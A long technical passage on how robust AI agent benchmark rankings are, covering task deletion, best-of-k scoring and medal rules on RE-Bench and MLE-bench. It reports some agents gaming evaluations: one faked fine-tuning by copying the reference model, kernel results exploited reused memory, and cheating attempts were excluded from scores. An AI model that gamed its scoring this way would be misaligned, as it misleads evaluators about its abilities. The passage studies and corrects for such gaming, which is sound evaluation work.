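Inspecting the influential cases does carry over to agent rankings. Huang and colleagues had a strong AI judge review the two decisive votes, and it rated both as untypical of what users would prefer. An analyst can review the run logs of a decisive task in the same way, and more thoroughly, because there are only a few tasks to read.

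### Does worst-case deletion exaggerate the uncertainty?

A critic can object that the search removes A's biggest wins, a worst case that would not happen in practice, whereas a fresh sample of tasks would include some of A's wins and some of its losses. On this view, a small reversing set is weak evidence of whether the result would hold up on new tasks.

The evidence supports much of this objection. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that deleting votes at random barely changed the overall ranking, although targeted deletions did change it. Their stricter test required the lower-ranked model to move far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped, which took about 13 times as many changes on average. On AgentHPOBench, only two of the 27,405 possible sets of four tasks reverse Claude's lead when dropped, or about one in 14,000.

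Removing many tasks by a neutral rule can leave rankings mostly unchanged. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* kept only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and largely preserved the rankings. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails have paired differences close to zero, so removing them has little effect on which agent leads.

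Broderick and colleagues agree that their measure isn't a standard error, and they recommend using both. The two can lead to very different conclusions in large datasets, because the standard error shrinks as the data grow while the share of observations needed to reverse a given average stays about the same. With 100,000 normally distributed observations, for example, removing the most favourable 1 percent can reverse an average 8.5 standard errors above zero. Sampling error can't plausibly explain such a result, but the result might not hold in a slightly different population.

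This kind of disagreement is rare on research benchmarks because they have so few tasks. With 30 tasks, reversing a lead that just reaches significance requires dropping about seven, nearly a quarter of the suite. For most suites, an interval across tasks is therefore the better guide to whether a lead would recur on new tasks.

The reversing set is more useful for problems that affect particular tasks rather than random ones. Someone may find a bug in a decisive task, or the next version of the suite may drop a whole category. A benchmark builder with different interests might never have included the two Cora tasks. A reader who knows which four tasks support Claude's lead can judge whether any of these possibilities is realistic. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold for somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

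### Leaving out whole benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues ran a larger version of the same check. They left out each of nine benchmarks in turn and refitted their statistical model each time. Their data were 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

Reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code. The estimated signal in the combined model ranking then fell below twice the noise, the bottom of Hardy and colleagues' reference range. CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks, compared with 307 in the programming benchmark USACO. Hardy and colleagues traced much of CORE-Bench Hard's influence to one scaffold, CORE Agent, which showed the largest differences between models on that benchmark.

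Removing any single model changed very little. The share of variation due to differences between models stayed between 2.8 and 3.6 percent. The leaderboard has dozens of models but few benchmarks that distinguish them well, so losing one of those benchmarks does more harm than losing one model.

Dropping a benchmark often removes a scaffold too, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Removing AssistantBench also breaks the only link between another benchmark's scaffold and the rest of the data. An analyst who drops groups of tasks should check which comparisons are lost.

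Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark shows why more tasks can't solve every problem. With T tasks and S scaffolds,

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_mt / T + V_ms / S + V_rest / (T × S))

Here V_model is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_mt measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, V_ms how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and V_rest the remaining variation. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the formula approaches

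V_model / (V_model + V_ms / S)

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the scaffold term, so if V_ms equals V_model and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. On Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark with 300 tasks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

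To support a claim about models, the analyst should drop each scaffold in turn, as well as each task. If there is only one scaffold, the analyst should collect results on a second.

### Refitting time horizons

Deleting one task can change both the position and the steepness of the logistic curve behind a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An invented agent shows the effect:

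| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The agent does surprisingly well on the 16-hour task. The fitted horizon is 3.5 hours with all seven tasks, but without the longest task it falls to 2.1 hours and the curve becomes twice as steep. If the curve kept its old steepness and only shifted, the horizon would be 2.4 hours.

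A success on a very short task barely matters because the curve already predicts it, but an unexpected success on the longest task matters a lot because there are no results from even longer tasks to show whether the agent can handle work of that length.

A logistic curve takes a fraction of a second to fit, so an analyst can run an exact search. METR's earlier suite of 83 tasks has 37 units when each task family counts as one, so dropping each unit in turn takes 37 refits and dropping every pair takes 666.

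To check a claim about how fast horizons are growing, the analyst has to refit all the agents after each deletion and then refit the growth trend, because every horizon is estimated from the same tasks. If a deletion changes every horizon by the same percentage, the estimated doubling time stays the same. But suppose recent agents all do unexpectedly well on one long task, while older agents all fail it, as expected from their curves. Deleting that task lowers the recent horizons and barely changes the older ones, so the estimated doubling time gets longer.

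## RE-Bench: the kernel task and comparisons with human experts

RE-Bench has only seven tasks and no upper limit on scores, so a single task can decide whether agents outperform people. The likeliest one to do so asks for a faster GPU kernel, a small low-level program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. METR researcher Neev Parikh described all seven tasks in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview recorded in December 2024:

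| Task | What the agent or person does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a kernel | Writes fast GPU code for a given function | Running time |
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Speeds up a fine-tuning script without changing what it does | Running time |
| Scaling law experiment | Predicts the best settings for a training run from runs at most a fifth as large | Loss |
| Restricted architecture | Builds a language model without division or exponentiation | Loss |
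| Fix embedding | Repairs a language model whose word representations are in the wrong order | Loss |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Trains a small model to answer questions | Win rate |
| Rust code contests | Builds a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Win rate |

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. METR wanted tasks on which people could score above 0 quickly but wouldn't reach the maximum in eight hours. The task's designer wrote the reference solution, which scores 1, typically over several days. Later gains are harder, so moving from 0.8 to 1.0 takes more skill than moving from 0 to 0.2.

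The 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts averaged 0.64. METR recorded scores after two hours and after eight, and asked participants to do well at both points, which it acknowledges may have lowered both scores. Participants could use language models. Most attempted one task and nobody has a seven-task average to compare with an agent's, so the human average combines different people's results on different tasks.

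### Why the kernel task can carry an average

In the kernel task, correct code can still be made faster, and every improvement raises the score. RE-Bench lets agents check their score as they work, and timing a kernel takes moments, whereas testing a new training recipe requires training a model. An agent can therefore try many kernels in the time a person needs to understand the problem.

In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR gave most models 300 attempts at each of about 220 kernel problems from another benchmark, and speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. The best solution from any agent made code at least 5 percent faster on 93 percent of problems and 6.5 times as fast on 5.4 percent. The largest speedup was 30-fold.

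Best-of-k scoring gives a rare success more weight than plain averaging does. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), evaluators ran an agent 24 times per task, drew many random samples of 16 runs, and kept the best score in each sample. If one kernel run scored 3.0 and the other 23 scored 0.5, the plain average would be 0.60. A sample of 16, drawn with replacement, would include the 3.0 run 49 percent of the time, so the best score would average 1.73 across samples. This one run would raise a seven-task average by 0.16 more under best-of-16 scoring than under plain averaging.

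According to The Cognitive Revolution, people struggled with the kernel task, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher than any other participant, human or AI. o1-preview's solution was good, but a METR staff member later beat it by combining ideas from several attempts. Parikh noted that METR couldn't recruit some of the best specialists, such as GPU engineers at chip companies. Part of an agent's margin over people on this task may therefore also reflect which experts were available.

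It is also easy to score well on speed tasks without achieving a genuine speedup. In the LLM Foundry task, one agent proposed copying the reference model instead of training a new one, then changing a few weights slightly to simulate training. METR removed an implausibly fast result from its kernel study. The code had probably picked up the correct answer from reused memory. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests for a subtler problem by comparing a kernel's speedup in isolation with its speedup in a real training run. It counts the kernel as reward hacking (exploiting the scoring method) if the isolated speedup exceeds 2 percent and the kernel then either loses more than half of that speedup in training or crashes.

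Evaluators can reduce the effect of one extreme score by changing how they average or scale scores. METR's kernel study used the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the speedups together and taking a root. With 220 problems, raising one from no speedup to a 30-fold speedup increases the geometric mean by only 1.6 percent. With seven tasks, as in RE-Bench, the same change would increase it by 63 percent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) instead limits every score to a range from 0 to 1. It has 36 tasks, some of them in a family devoted to GPU code, so no kernel task can add more than 0.028 to an agent's average.

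### The dispute over o4-mini

In 2025, a commentator on a chart of RE-Bench scores argued that OpenAI's o4-mini had improved significantly, but only because of the kernel task. The commentator wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on kernel optimisation, and wanted to see gains across more tasks before being convinced. OpenAI's larger o3 model had the lowest average on the chart. Someone pointed out in reply that the chart covered only five tasks, and said not to read much into o3's poor result. Another reply was that o3 might have lost points by trying to cheat, or that the difference could be noise.

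Both sides were reading a chart, and neither calculated the result without the kernel task. The claim is easy to test with task-by-task scores. If the kernel task alone put o4-mini ahead of an earlier model, o4-mini's margin on that task must be at least as large as its total lead across all five tasks. The objection about sample size would still apply to the four remaining tasks.

METR's later pass/fail results for the same models, published by Stanford AIMS Lab, show a different pattern. o3 passed 19.3 percent of runs, o4-mini 18.2 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.4 percent. If the runs were spread evenly over seven tasks, a model that passed every kernel run and no others would have a pass rate of about 14 percent, so o4-mini probably passed at least one other task. This is some evidence that kernels don't explain all of its improvement, though a pass rate over seven tasks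 can't settle a question about average scores over five.

### Lucky guesses on the scaling-law task

METR left one task, the scaling-law experiment, out of its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation. It judged that best-of-k scoring gave models an unfair advantage on this task, because they often did well through a lucky choice of numbers and wouldn't have tried different ones on their own.

Taking the best of many short runs can give an agent a large advantage. Suppose a guess has a 10 percent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. A person who makes one eight-hour attempt scores 0.10 on average. An agent that splits the eight hours into 16 half-hour runs and keeps the best result averages 0.81, because only one of its 16 guesses has to succeed. Although each guess is equally likely to succeed for both, this task alone would put the agent 0.10 ahead on a seven-task average.

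Best-of-k is fair when the participant can tell which attempt was best. On most RE-Bench tasks an agent can, because it can see its score while it works. So a scaffold could make several attempts in sequence and submit the best one, as METR staff point out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post on the Substack blog joelbkr. On the scaling-law task, participants can't see their score, so an evaluator who picks the best attempt uses information the participants don't have.

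Google DeepMind kept the scaling-law experiment but scored it by the average of all runs, while using best-of-16 for the other tasks. In the example above, averaging reduces the agent's score from 0.81 to 0.10. Averaging seems the better choice if the task measures a useful skill, since it removes the benefit of extra guesses and keeps the evidence. Deleting the task is simpler, but it removes a seventh of the data from a suite of seven tasks.

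METR's summary ranks DeepSeek-V3 very slightly above GPT-4o on the six remaining tasks, but its results section ranks DeepSeek-V3 below GPT-4o. The two models are so close that putting the scaling-law task back, under either scoring rule, could easily determine which ranks higher.

### Running the check against human experts

An analyst who drops a task from a comparison with people has to recompute both averages. Suppose an agent averages 0.70 over seven tasks, with 1.50 on the kernel task, and people average 0.64, with 0.20 on the kernel task. The agent leads by 0.06. Without the kernel task, the agent's average falls to 0.57 and the human average rises to 0.71, so people lead by 0.15. An analyst who left the human average at 0.64 would put the human lead at only 0.07.

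The comparison also depends on the time budget. People made little progress in the first two hours, when they were mostly reading and planning, and then improved faster than the agents. Agents improved almost immediately but tended to get stuck later. The human curve therefore starts lower and eventually crosses the agents' curve. The time budget at which the curves cross is often the main result reported, and dropping one task can change it.

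The scores below are invented. On the kernel task, the agent scores 0.60, 1.60, 1.90 and 2.20 at the four budgets, and people score 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.75.

| Time budget | Agent, all seven tasks | People, all seven tasks | Agent, without kernel | People, without kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 8 hours | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 16 hours | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
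| 32 hours | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

With all seven tasks, human experts overtake the agent between 16 and 32 hours. Without the kernel task, they overtake it between two and eight hours. The agent leads at two hours either way, but its lead over a full eight-hour working day depends on the kernel task.

METR has no human attempts longer than eight hours. It estimates a 16-hour score by taking the better of two people's eight-hour attempts, and a 32-hour score by taking the best of four. An analyst can calculate these scores without simulation. If a task has n attempts, sorted from the lowest score s_1 to the highest s_n, then

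expected best of k = Σ_i s_i × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The top attempt gets a weight of k/n. RE-Bench has about ten human attempts per task, so the influence of the best person grows quickly with the budget:

| Human time budget | Attempts combined (k) | Weight of the best attempt out of ten |
|---|---|---|
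| 8 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 20% |
| 32 hours | 4 | 40% |
| 64 hours | 8 | 80% |

At 64 hours, only the top three of the ten attempts affect the score. One exceptional kernel programmer could raise the human average at long budgets but barely change it at eight hours. In addition to dropping whole tasks, the analyst should therefore drop the best human attempt from one task at a time.

The full check works as follows:

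1. Choose the budgets in advance and divide each into runs of a fixed length, such as 16 half-hour agent runs or one eight-hour human attempt.
2. Calculate the expected best-of-k score on every task, for the agent and for people. Use plain averages where participants can't see their scores.
3. Subtract the human score from the agent's on each task, and average the differences at each budget.
4. Drop each task from both sides, average again, and record the two budgets between which people overtake the agent.
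5. Redraw the human attempts and the agent runs separately within each task, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.

Step 5 shows how much the crossing point depends on which people took part and on chance variation in the agent's runs. Estimating the uncertainty from the choice of tasks requires a separate step, which resamples whole tasks along with all their human attempts and agent runs. A few people attempted more than one task, so keeping each person's attempts together would be more accurate, but with 61 people and 71 attempts it should make little difference.

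Resampling is least reliable at long budgets. A simulated best score can never exceed the best recorded score, so a curve built from too few runs flattens even if the agent would have kept improving. In the joelbkr post, METR staff recall that early RE-Bench curves seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 samples, and that the bend disappeared when they collected more data. They don't say what caused the bend, but too few runs can produce this shape.

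METR estimates human performance at 16 hours from the better of two separate eight-hour attempts. This benefits from having two different experts, but it misses what one person would remember from the first eight hours. METR acknowledges that its extrapolation may not show how well people would do with more time. A crossing point at 16 or 32 hours is partly a product of this method, so the comparison at eight hours is the most trustworthy.

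### Google DeepMind's averages

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports an average score of 0.96 for that model. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, both above the reference solution. Google DeepMind omits the two tasks that need internet access, which are fine-tuning GPT-2 and the Rust contests. If all three averages cover the same five tasks, the summed score rises by 0.40 from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro, and by 1.15 from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

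Two tasks seem to account for most of the smaller gain. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro performed much like the Gemini 2.5 models except on LLM Foundry and the scaling-law experiment, where it scored roughly twice as high. Dropping both tasks would leave little or no improvement. Dropping only one might do the same, since a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 on a single task would account for the entire 0.40.

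For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model card gives actual running times on LLM Foundry. The original script took 300 seconds, the human reference 94, and the model's version 47. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human-normalised baseline score. How much the task contributes to the average of 1.27 depends on how an evaluator converts seconds into a score:

| Scale | Model's score | Highest possible score | Five-task average without LLM Foundry |
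|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Logarithm of running time | 1.60 | None | 1.19 |
| Reference time divided by model's time | 2.00 | None | 1.09 |
| Speed (one divided by running time) | 2.46 | None | 0.97 |

Parikh loosely agreed with his interviewer that METR's scale is a straight line between the starting and reference solutions. If that line is measured in seconds, no script could score more than 1.46, so the "double" in the model card must refer to something else, perhaps half the reference time. The model's average stays above the reference in three of the four cases. On the speed scale, the claim that the model beats the reference would depend on this one task.

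Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is harder to overturn. The order would reverse only if Gemini 3 Pro's script had taken more than about 180 seconds under the logarithmic scale, or more than about 283 under the scale of seconds saved. If an agent cheated undetected with a script that copied the reference model in one second, it would score 4.9 on the logarithmic scale. Even with zeros on the other six tasks of the full suite, it would average 0.70 and beat the human average of 0.64.

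### Pass rates near the ceiling

In Stanford AIMS Lab's pass/fail table, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 97.4 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 62.2, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 35.1, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with 35.0 each. These averages appear to pool runs, since they match 38 passes in 39 runs, 28 in 45, 20 in 57, and 14 in 40 for each of the last two.

Calculating the exact effect of deleting a task would require the counts for each task, but the totals limit how large that effect could be. Claude Opus 4.6 failed one run, so its pooled rate can't fall below 95 percent after a deletion unless the deleted task supplied more than half of its runs. If Claude Opus 4.5's 45 runs were spread evenly, each task had six or seven, so deleting one could remove at most seven failures and raise the model's rate to 74 percent. No single task therefore explains the first-place result.

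By contrast, the table gives almost no evidence about how the three models near 35 percent rank against each other. Deleting a task with six runs could lower GPT-5.2's score to 24 percent if it had passed them all, or raise it to 41 percent if it had failed them all. Even without a deletion, one more pass would put GPT-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Gemini 3 Pro's 35 percent is compatible with its average of 1.04 in Google DeepMind's evaluation because the two figures measure different things. The 35 percent is the share of individual runs that reach a pass mark, over seven tasks. The 1.04 comes mostly from the best of 16 runs, with no cap on the score, over five tasks. If an agent had a 35 percent chance of passing each run of a task, it would pass at least one run out of 16 about 99.9 percent of the time. A result can therefore look dependent on one task under one scoring rule and evenly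 spread under another, so the deletion check has to use the same rule as the claim.

The check is too easy to pass when scores are near the maximum. An agent that passes nearly every run scores almost the same on every task, so dropping any one task barely changes its overall score. But the ranking of two such agents can depend on a single task. If another model passed all 39 of its runs, it would lead Claude Opus 4.6 because of one failed run, and dropping the task with that failure would produce a tie.

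Continuous scores can still separate two such agents, but they bring back the risk that the kernel task alone decides which of them leads.

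## MLE-bench: the effect of single competitions

An attempt at an MLE-bench competition either wins a medal or doesn't, which limits how much one competition can raise an agent's average. The kernel task on RE-Bench has no such limit. But medals are much easier to win in some MLE-bench competitions than in others, and one easy competition can account for most of the medals in a set of results.

### How a score becomes a medal

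To turn a submission's place on the human leaderboard into a medal, OpenAI applies Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

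The rules vary with the number of teams so that a medal reflects a similar achievement in every competition, but the share of teams that win gold still shrinks quickly as competitions grow. A competition on detecting insults in online comments had 50 teams, so the top five, or 10 percent, won gold. A later one on toxic comments had 4,539 teams, and the top 19, or 0.4 percent, won gold.

The age of a competition also matters. The insults competition was held in 2012, and its gold cutoff is an AUC of 0.833, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1). The research agent *ScienceFlow* averaged 0.959. The human teams competed before today's pretrained language models existed, so a modern agent can easily beat their best scores.

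In other competitions, tiny differences decide the medal. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* rescales each gold cutoff so that a do-nothing submission scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The cutoff is 0.10 in a competition to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, and 0.997 in one on tabular data.

The human cutoffs and the agents' scores often come from different test sets, because many Kaggle competitions never released their test sets and OpenAI built new ones from the training data. *KompeteAI* (2025) submitted agents' solutions for the Lite competitions to Kaggle and found lower medal rates there than on MLE-bench. This difference weakens claims about how agents compare with people, but it affects a comparison between two agents only if the new test sets help one more than the other.

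### Converting points into competitions

For a medal rate over J competitions with K runs of each,

lead in competitions = lead in percentage points × J / 100

lead in attempts = lead in competitions × K

On all 75 competitions, each competition accounts for 1.33 points, and each of its three runs for 0.44. On a selection of 17, the figures are 5.88 and 1.96. A 5-point lead therefore equals nearly four competitions on the full benchmark but less than one on the smaller selection.

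Four published comparisons show the range of reported leads. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a medal rate 4.0 points above that of the next system, Operand ensemble. *ScienceFlow* reports a lead of 4.92 points over the best earlier result, from the agent MLEvolve. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 medals for its own system, Praxist, and 55 for Anthropic's Claude Code. In the MLE-World study by Ko and colleagues, the search method Pairwise has a gold rate 3.9 points above the baseline's.

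| Comparison | Competitions × runs | Lead in points | Lead in attempts | Fewest competitions that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM Agent over Operand ensemble | 75 × 3 | 4.0 | 9 | 4 |
| ScienceFlow over MLEvolve | 75 × 3 | 4.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Praxist over Claude Code | 75 × 1 | 6.7 | 5 | 6 |
| Pairwise over the baseline (golds only) | 17 × 3 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the leader won a medal in every run of the deleted competitions and its rival won none. The actual number is usually higher, but calculating it requires results for each competition.

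The choice of which medals to count can affect a ranking more than removing any small set of competitions. Operand ensemble ranks second of the nine systems in *The FM Agent* by medals of any colour, but sixth by golds, because more than half of its medals were bronze.

### MLE-World: one competition with most of the golds

Ko and colleagues trained a small model, MLE-World, to predict what a machine learning program will print when it runs. An agent can use these predictions to compare several candidate programs and run only one. The study tested five ways of doing so, along with a baseline agent that had no predictions:

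- Sequential revises a program several times, using the predicted output of each version.
- Pairwise has a language model compare candidates two at a time.
- Fusion combines several candidates into a new program.
- Best-of-N takes the candidate with the best predicted score.
- UCB also gives extra credit to candidates whose outcome is uncertain.

Each of the six methods had three eight-hour runs on each of 17 Lite competitions, for 306 attempts in all. They won 31 gold medals, 17 of them in the insults competition, where only one of the 18 attempts, a Fusion run, missed gold.

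| Method | Golds on insults | Other golds | Gold rate, all 17 | Gold rate without insults | Mean percentile, all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 3 | 5 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 42.8 |
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 36.9 |
| Sequential | 3 | 3 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 41.1 |
| UCB | 3 | 2 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 45.1 |
| Fusion | 2 | 1 | 5.9% | 2.1% | 47.2 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 0 | 5.9% | 0.0% | 39.5 |
| All six | 17 | 14 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 42.1 |

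Without the insults competition, the overall gold rate falls from 10.1 to 4.9 percent, but the ranking barely changes. Pairwise still leads, the baseline and Sequential still tie for second, and UCB is still fourth. Fusion moves ahead of Best-of-N, which it had tied only because one Fusion run missed gold on insults.

The order stays the same because the deletion removes three gold medals from every method except Fusion, which loses two. Pairwise's lead over the baseline grows slightly, from 3.9 to 4.2 points, because its two extra golds are now divided by 48 attempts instead of 51.

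Counting medals of any colour gives the same pattern. The overall rate falls from 21.9 to 17.4 percent, Pairwise stays first, and Fusion moves from a four-way tie for second to second place alone.

A report that these agents win gold in 10 percent of attempts should mention the insults competition, but that competition has little effect on whether Pairwise wins more golds than Fusion. The choice of competitions also affects how high a score is. *EurekAgent* sorted the Lite competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals, then drew two easy, two medium and three hard ones. Its medal rate of 85.71 percent depends partly on that mix.

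### What does reverse the order

Switching from gold medals to leaderboard percentile changes the MLE-World ranking far more than deleting the insults competition does. The percentile, which *MLEvolve* (2026) calls the beat ratio, is the share of human competitors that a submission beats. Ko and colleagues count an invalid submission as zero.

Ranking the methods by percentile instead of gold rate moves Fusion from joint last to first and the baseline from joint second to last. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 13 are not tied on gold rate. Switching to percentile reverses the order of eight of those 13 pairs, while deleting the insults competition reverses none.

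The two measures reward different things. Fusion won only three golds, but 49 of its 51 attempts produced valid submissions, and the 46 that didn't win gold beat 45.8 percent of human entries on average. The baseline won six golds but had 11 invalid attempts. A user who wants a usable result every time would prefer Fusion, while one who can make many attempts and keep the best might prefer Pairwise.

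Percentiles have their own weakness. Human scores often cluster, so a small difference in score can become a large difference in percentile. In a competition on normalising English text, an accuracy of 0.964 beats 6 percent of entries and 0.990 beats 47 percent. The percentile ranking isn't stable either. In the paper's main comparison, which allows 12 hours per run instead of eight, UCB comes first and Fusion fourth.

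A single run can also change the ranking by gold medals. The 14 golds outside the insults competition came from four competitions. In three of them, gold requires beating about 99 percent of entries. In the fourth, which involves spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of 1,221 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so any medal requires a perfect score and a run that scores 0.99996 gets none.

Each of these runs moves a method's gold rate by 2.0 points. One more gold would have tied UCB with the baseline, and two near misses would have erased Pairwise's lead.

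### Deletions that the published results don't allow

Ko and colleagues report the number of golds in each competition, but break them down by method only for the insults competition. Another 12 competitions produced no golds. Deleting any one of these reduces every method's attempts from 51 to 48 and leaves the order of methods by golds unchanged. Readers can therefore work out the order by golds after 13 of the 17 possible single-competition deletions.

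For the other four competitions, a reader can only work out limits on how much deleting each one would change the ranking. Three of them produced four golds each. If Pairwise won three of the four golds in one of these and the baseline won none, deleting that competition would leave Pairwise with five golds and the baseline with six. The cactus competition produced only two golds, so deleting it could at worst leave Pairwise tied for first.

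For percentiles, the paper gives only the highest and lowest of the six methods' averages in each competition, but this is enough to rule out most reversals. Fusion leads UCB by an average of 2.10 points, or 35.7 points summed over 17 competitions. By the reversal rule for a plain average, deleting a competition puts UCB ahead only if Fusion beat UCB there by more than 35.7 points. The highest and lowest averages differ by that much in only four competitions, which involve cats and dogs, plant disease, bird sounds and English text. Fusion stays first after any of the other 13 deletions, because it leads the remaining methods by more than it leads UCB.

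Failed runs affect this lead more than the choice of competitions does. Of the 2.10 points, 1.98 come from six cases in which only one of the two methods submitted a valid solution. When both did, they performed almost equally well.

No MLE-bench paper appears to include a full leave-one-competition-out analysis. For medal rates, this analysis requires only a table of medals by competition and agent, which in this study would have 17 rows and six columns.

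### ScienceFlow's lead across 75 competitions

ScienceFlow won medals in 54, 53 and 51 competitions in its three runs of the full benchmark, for a total of 158 medals in 225 attempts, or 70.2 percent. MLEvolve's rate of 65.3 percent corresponds to 147 medals.

The ScienceFlow paper lists all 75 competitions but not the number of medals the agent won in each. The agent won at least one medal in 54 competitions, so it could have won at most 162 medals over three runs, and it won all but four of those. At least 71 of the 75 competitions must therefore have had the same outcome, medal or no medal, in all three runs.

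This consistency explains the small published standard error of 1.18 points, which covers only variation between runs. The standard error across competitions is about 5.2 points. The lead over MLEvolve has its own standard error, which depends on the difference between the two agents' results in each competition.

The paper doesn't give its rivals' medals by competition, so a reader can't delete one competition at a time from both sides. It does give every system's medal rate by difficulty tier, and those rates convert into counts:

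| Tier | Attempts | ScienceFlow medals | MLEvolve medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (22 competitions) | 66 | 53 | 53 |
| Medium (38 competitions) | 114 | 85 | 73 |
| High (15 competitions) | 45 | 20 | 21 |
| All 75 | 225 | 158 | 147 |

ScienceFlow's whole lead comes from the Medium tier. Without that tier, MLEvolve leads by 74 medals to 73. Removing half the benchmark is a drastic test, but it shows that ScienceFlow did better than MLEvolve only on competitions of medium difficulty and about equally well on the rest.

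MLEvolve also had less time per competition than ScienceFlow, 12 hours rather than 24. In each of four Medium competitions, the ScienceFlow paper reports that successful runs took more than 22 hours on average to win their first medal. Since no run lasted longer than 24 hours, every medal in those four came well after hour 12.

ScienceFlow missed only two medals in the Medium competitions where it won any, so these four competitions supplied between 10 and 12 of its medals. In a fifth competition the average was 12.03 hours, so at least one more medal came after 12 hours. If only medals won in the first 12 hours counted, ScienceFlow would have at most 147, the same as MLEvolve. This cutoff is somewhat unfair to ScienceFlow, which might have worked differently under a 12-hour limit.

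ScienceFlow could also use two GPUs. The paper estimates that ScienceFlow's medal rate would have fallen to 63.6 percent, below MLEvolve's, if it had been limited to one. This estimate is probably too low, because it apparently counts the six competitions in which ScienceFlow used two GPUs as failures.

Removing any three competitions could not reverse ScienceFlow's lead. Giving both agents the same amount of time might erase it, but a leave-one-competition-out check would not show this.

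### Praxist: one sweep of each system

Li, Murtadha and colleagues ran Praxist and Claude Code once each on all 75 competitions. Praxist used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and won 60 medals, 49 of them gold. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8 and won 55 medals, including 34 gold.

When each agent runs once per competition, the difference between their results combines a lasting difference between the agents with luck in both runs. If Praxist won a medal and Claude Code didn't, Praxist might beat Claude Code in that competition nearly every time, or the two might be equally likely to win a medal. In Wang's notation, the variance of the paired differences is V_task + V_run, and one run per agent can't separate the two terms.

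An analyst can still calculate a standard error across competitions, because the error of the average depends on the sum of the two parts. But this limits what a deletion can show, because removing a competition that only Praxist won removes an unknown mixture of skill and luck. ScienceFlow's first and third runs differed by three medals with no change to the agent, and Praxist's whole lead is five medals.

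The paper discusses 19 competitions in detail. Of the two agents, only Praxist won a medal in four of them, and only Claude Code won one in another four. Praxist finished five medals ahead overall, so it must have won a medal in at least nine competitions where Claude Code did not. The split most favourable to Praxist is therefore nine to four. If each agent were equally likely to win each of those 13 competitions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27 percent of the time. Any further competitions that only one of them won would weaken the evidence for Praxist.

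Five other competitions account for most or all of Praxist's lead over Claude Code. After a screen for severe cheating, Claude Code had no accepted score in these five, and the paper counts each as no medal. Without them, Claude Code has 55 medals and Praxist has between 55 and 60. In four of the five, Praxist scored better than ScienceFlow's average, and ScienceFlow won medals in all four. Praxist therefore almost certainly won at least four medals in the five, which leaves it a lead of at most one medal across the other 70 competitions.

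Praxist also had rule-breaking attempts, but the paper handled them differently from Claude Code's. In nine competitions, an integrity check excluded Praxist's best attempt and related ones, and the paper substituted a clean submission. Seven of these substitutes won medals. If all nine counted as no medal, as Claude Code's five did, Claude Code would lead by 55 to 53. Using a clean submission is defensible when one exists, but which system leads depends on how excluded results are counted.

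The Praxist score in each competition is the highest official score among the attempts that passed the check. This is a form of best-of-k scoring, and it helps most in competitions where attempts fall on both sides of a medal cutoff.

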